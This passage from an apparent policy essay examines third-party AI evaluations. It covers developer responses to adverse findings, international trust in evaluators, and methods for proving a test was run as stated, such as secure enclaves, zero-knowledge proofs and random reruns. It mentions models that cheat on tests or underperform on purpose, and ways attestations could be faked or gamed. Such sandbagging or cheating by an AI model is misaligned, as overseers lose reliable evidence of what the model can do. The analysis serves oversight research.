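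The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that companies should have to prove their systems safe, but outside evaluation lets them carry on until somebody else proves a particular system dangerous. It quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The criticism is fair of most capability tests, but it applies less to METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, where METR asked whether Anthropic had made an adequate case and said that it hadn't. An audit can put the burden of proof on the developer in this way, but only a regulator or a contract can force a developer that fails to meet it to stop.

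### Do companies change anything afterwards?

Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their emissions because the regulator could act on what the auditors found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for similar effects in AI. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

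The authors classed 179 of these findings as significant risks and looked for a public response from the company to each. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments and other policy bodies took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case led to a binding action.

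The companies may have done more than this, because a developer counts as not having responded if it quietly fixes a flaw before release or doesn't credit the people who found it. OpenAI's reported fixes to GPT-5 after AISI's tests suggest that private testing can work well. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The paper's lead author, Stephen Casper, also signed the letter on embedded evaluators and has an interest in the subject, but the strict definition of a response probably affects the result more than any bias of his.

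For a party that can't test, an undisclosed fix is nearly as unhelpful as no fix. It can read about a model's serious flaw in an evaluator's report, but in six cases out of seven it can't find out from the company whether anyone acted on it. This lack of disclosure is much easier to correct than the shortage of evaluators. A developer could publish a short reply to every serious finding, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing, and the evaluator could then test any fix. METR and Redwood would need only limited further access to check the patches that OpenAI says it made after the monitoring pilot.

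### Would Beijing, Brussels or Nairobi believe them?

METR is based in Berkeley, California, and most of the other evaluators in these agreements are also American or British. Their independence from developers doesn't make them independent of the American or British government. An American nonprofit has to obey American law, and it depends on access that the American government has reportedly tried to ration.

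Beijing therefore has good reason to treat "safe" and "dangerous" reports differently. If METR says that an American model misbehaved, a Chinese official can probably believe it, since neither the developer nor the US government had much to gain from the news. The official has less reason to believe METR when it says a model passed, because he can't see the redacted evidence and had no say in who examined it. The report on Anthropic's speed falls in between, because it could be a warning or a boast about the American lead.

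The European Commission is closer to these evaluators in outlook and has a better alternative to trusting them. It could draw the outside experts for its own evaluations at random from a list, pay them itself and send a second team to check some of the results. This would copy most of the Gujarat design without needing the developer's agreement. The Commission would first have to recruit enough people, and the list would probably include some of the same American and British evaluators.

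Kenya can't appoint anyone to inspect OpenAI, but it belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes outside evaluators as crucial to supporting trusted adoption of AI. The Network could keep a list of qualified evaluators, much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons designates laboratories, and members could help choose from it. That would give Kenya and the EU a say in who runs the tests, but not China, which isn't a member.

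A multinational team would help because several people with different loyalties would see the same evidence. In the earlier example, a tester had a 30% chance of saying "safe" whatever the result, so a "safe" report left a risk of about 9%. If two such testers from different countries see the same result and either can publish it, a bad result stays hidden only if both want to hide it. If their biases are independent, the chance of that is 9% (30% of 30%), and the risk after a "safe" report falls to about 4.7%. With three testers it falls to about 3.3%, close to the 2.7% that an honest tester would leave.

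But the evaluators' biases may not be independent. Three evaluators from three countries could all be too lenient with a developer if they all need its goodwill. The calculation also fails if the developer can redact a dissenting view, so the right to publish matters more than the evaluators' nationalities. And a member from a rival country might have the opposite bias and call every American model dangerous. A majority verdict would hide this, whereas separate signed opinions, with the evidence for each, would let readers discount the ones they distrust.

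OpenAI and the US government seem very unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators to their offices at present, when even the British have had to negotiate for pre-release access. They would accept a European or Singaporean member much more easily. That might do little to persuade Beijing, but it would answer the simpler suspicion that one country's experts are vouching for that country's companies.

Kenya might gain more from helping to choose an audit's questions than from sending one person to San Francisco. For instance, none of the current agreements includes a question about attacks on old, unpatched government servers, though an American auditor could answer one well.

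## Can a test be proved to have been run as stated without revealing the model?

A ministry that reads an auditor's report has to trust that the auditor tested the right model with the right questions. Computer scientists can now give the ministry evidence to check part of this, without the developer revealing its model or the auditor revealing its questions. The most practical method uses secure computer chips, and it has worked on a Google model that runs on a single chip. The ministry can then rely less on the auditor, but it has to rely more on the company that made the chip.

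### One protocol, step by step

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one number in a model with billions of parameters produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the model from its fingerprint. The secure hardware is an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program and data it ran.

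The protocol below is close to the one that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, and the evaluator publishes one of the questions and grading software.
2. An enclave starts up with software that both have agreed on. It creates a new encryption key and signs a statement containing the key and the software's fingerprint.
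3. The developer and the evaluator each check this statement, encrypt their files with the key and send them in.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and calculates a score.
5. It signs a second statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. This goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.
6. The ministry checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

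The fingerprint wouldn't match if the developer had submitted a different, safer model, and a score the evaluator made up would have no valid signature.

| Party | Learns | Still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score, but not the questions | The chip maker, and that the evaluator's software can't carry the model out |
| Evaluator | The score, but not the model's parameters | The chip maker, and that the developer's software can't carry the questions out |
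| Ministry | The score and the fingerprints | The chip maker, whoever checked the software, and the evaluator's choice of questions |

The parties may also learn things by accident. For example, the amount of memory a test needs is a clue to the model's size, which Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of this technology, says can be highly sensitive.

The signature counts as evidence because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computer's owner would normally have to collude with the manufacturer to fake a result. If the secrets leak, anyone who has them can sign a false score. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves, so anyone relying on a signature also needs to know which enclave versions to reject.

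The software inside the enclave could also leak the questions by copying them and sending them to the developer. Ideally everyone can read the code, but developers want to hide some of the code that runs their models. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting a developer black out parts of it while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network.

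In Schnabl and colleagues' design, only a single overall result leaves the enclave. This protects both sides' secrets but gives the evaluator no transcripts to read, and AISI relies on transcripts to catch models that cheat. An evaluator that wants to look for cheating has to negotiate to see the model's answers as well as the score.

### Trials with Anthropic and Google

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried an early version with staff from Anthropic and AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined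 later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had missed the main goal, because neither side had put in anything confidential.

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside organisations had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its confidential parameters, and that Google hadn't seen their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used reserve prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed. These covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

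AVERI's staff received and graded the model's answers, so this pilot avoided the problem of a bare score. But Trask and colleagues' technical report contains no scores, so other governments have no result to rely on yet. Trask and colleagues also call Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier-class", which is generous for a light model from 2025.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the theory does. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and outsiders couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Trask and colleagues disclose all these gaps, and nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Staff from AVERI, the Singaporean institute, and Google wrote the report together, so it isn't an outside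 assessment of how well the method worked.

### Proofs without a secure chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The developer runs the model on its own computers, then produces a mathematical proof that a model with the published fingerprint gives a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the parameters. A relying party has to trust only the mathematics, the software and a file of starting values that somebody must generate honestly.

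*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can prove a test was run as stated without revealing the model. It works for many kinds of model. The system converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps, proves for each test question that every step is correct, and bundles the proofs with the score.

Producing the proofs is slow. Each proof for a small language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and a language model needs one proof for every token it writes. A 200-token answer would take more than six days to prove on one machine, though several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took only 2.69 seconds. The largest model in the experiments, part of an image generator, had about 1.07 million parameters.

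Proving time rises roughly in proportion to the number of arithmetic steps. Llama-3.1 8B, a modest model by current standards, has 32,000 times as many parameters as that small language model. South and colleagues' system is from 2024 and newer ones may be much faster, but they would have to be enormously faster to handle a frontier model.

### What the other methods cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B in an enclave, but on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the remaining difference. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, so a hacking task that used all of AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would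 take about 16 days, compared with less than three and a half hours on the GPU.

To fit the model in, they also had to compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9%. An enclave can attest that one is a compressed copy of the other, but that doesn't make them equally capable. A government that treated scores above 55% as dangerous would clear the copy but not the original.

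Enclaves on GPUs largely remove the speed problem. NVIDIA claims that its H100 chip loses less than 5% of its performance in secure mode, though Trask and colleagues cite this figure without reporting their own measurement. Their pilot used a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s. They plan to link many enclaves securely next, and they say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does.

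Random reruns are the simplest method to understand. The tester hands over a record of every run, and the relying party picks some at random to repeat on a computer that both sides trust. If the tester falsified 5 of 200 runs, repeating 40 would catch at least one false run about 68% of the time. With 20 falsified runs, the chance rises to about 99%. Each repeat must use the same settings and random choices as the original, because otherwise an honest run can come out differently and the relying party can only compare averages.

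| Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 1.07 million parameters | 46 minutes per token for a model with 250,000 |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | Llama-3.1 8B, compressed | 2.2 times the same processor without an enclave, 48 times a GPU |
| Enclave on a GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra, according to NVIDIA |
| Random reruns | Whatever the trusted computer can hold | About a fifth extra to repeat 40 runs in 200 |

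The figure for reruns leaves out the trusted computer. The developer has to believe this computer won't leak the model, and the relying party has to believe nobody has tampered with the computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, if an enclave had run the original FrontierMath, with its faulty answer keys, it would have produced a valid attestation of a misleading score.

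An attestation can confirm which harness and token limit the tester used, because both are part of the software. It can't rule out that a better harness would have got more out of the model. Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient elicitation as an open problem, and think it may be impossible for very advanced systems, which could underperform on purpose. Thorough testers may also want to retrain the model or examine its inner workings as they go, and it is hard to agree in advance on code for an investigation that changes with each finding.

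A developer could also test many versions and publish only the best attestation. Trask and colleagues mention a study that found one company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A log helps with this if it includes every test. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave publishes a statement when it starts as well as when it finishes, so an abandoned test would at least leave a record.

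The proof also covers only the model that went into the enclave. To show that customers get the same one, the developer has to run its public service in an enclave too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every answer a customer receives comes with an attestation that identifies the model and includes its test score. South and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, in which customers occasionally demand a proof for an answer they have already received. If a developer secretly used another model for 10% of its answers, demanding proofs for 29 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing the substitution.

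A harmless correction to a model changes its fingerprint as completely as a dangerous one, which is a problem when developers revise the model between the test and the launch. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. For Zero Energy, matching fingerprints could have shown other governments whether OpenAI went on to sell the model that AISI tested, as long as the safeguards AISI switched off were in separate software and not in the parameters.

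Even a perfect match between the tested and released models gives a government little information about how the developer uses its models internally or protects them from theft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems around a model change. They also say that audits at the two highest AI Assurance Levels aren't yet feasible.

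### Could Washington and Beijing use this?

Scher and Thiergart ask how two rival governments could check each other's evaluations under an agreement on AI. They think the technical methods for basic tests are nearly worked out in theory, but that existing chips may not withstand a hostile government. NVIDIA did not design its secure mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and a government has unlimited physical access to the chips on its own territory. If it extracted a signing key from one, it could sign any score it liked, and the other side would see a valid signature.

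The chip makers' nationality is also an obstacle. The secure hardware in all of these trials came from American companies, so the Chinese government would have to believe that none of them had given the US government a key. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating a test on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. With one American chip and one Chinese chip, both makers would have to cheat to fool everybody. However, a flaw in either chip could leak the model, so an American developer is very unlikely to load an unreleased model onto the Chinese one.

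Governments could instead send inspectors to watch the tests, much as American engineers once went to Semipalatinsk to measure a Soviet nuclear explosion. Or the two sides could build a data centre that both trust. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors with enough access to be sure it's the right model may also learn enough to help copy it.

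None of these methods reveals a model that a government keeps secret, so a government could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that more capable systems are in use, but they admit that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

In 2024 they estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a reliable check that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. Google's pilot is progress towards such a check, but the parties involved were willing to cooperate, so it doesn't show that the method would survive an attack by a government.

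### Can Nairobi check the proof itself?

An ordinary computer can check a signature or a zero-knowledge proof in a few seconds, so a ministry in Nairobi can do it. Interpreting the result is harder, because somebody has to work out which program a fingerprint of the enclave's software belongs to and read that program for ways to cheat.

Trask and colleagues answer that the ministry can delegate this work. If the software has a reproducible build, everyone who builds it from the public source code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. The ministry could ask a local university, a German agency and a Singaporean institute to build it, then compare the fingerprints they report. One honest institution that published a mismatch would be enough to expose a substituted program. The ministry would still depend on experts, but it could choose them itself. They could also check one another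 without the developer's permission, whereas very few people could contradict an auditor who works inside OpenAI.

Nobody could have done this fully for Google's pilot, because building parts of the software required private signing keys. Matching fingerprints show only that the program was built from the published code, so someone competent still has to read that code.

Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something as simple as the padlock that web browsers display for a secure connection. Such a symbol would let officials who know nothing about cryptography use attestations. But a browser's padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and fraudulent websites can have one. An official who saw a padlock next to a safety score might easily mistake it for approval of the test. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards,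 which could specify what such a symbol would cover.

The lowest layers of software in the chip are closed, so outside experts can't rebuild them, and ministries in Paris and Nairobi alike have to trust the chip maker about them. Every customer gets the same layers, which makes it difficult for a manufacturer to plant a flaw aimed at Kenya alone.
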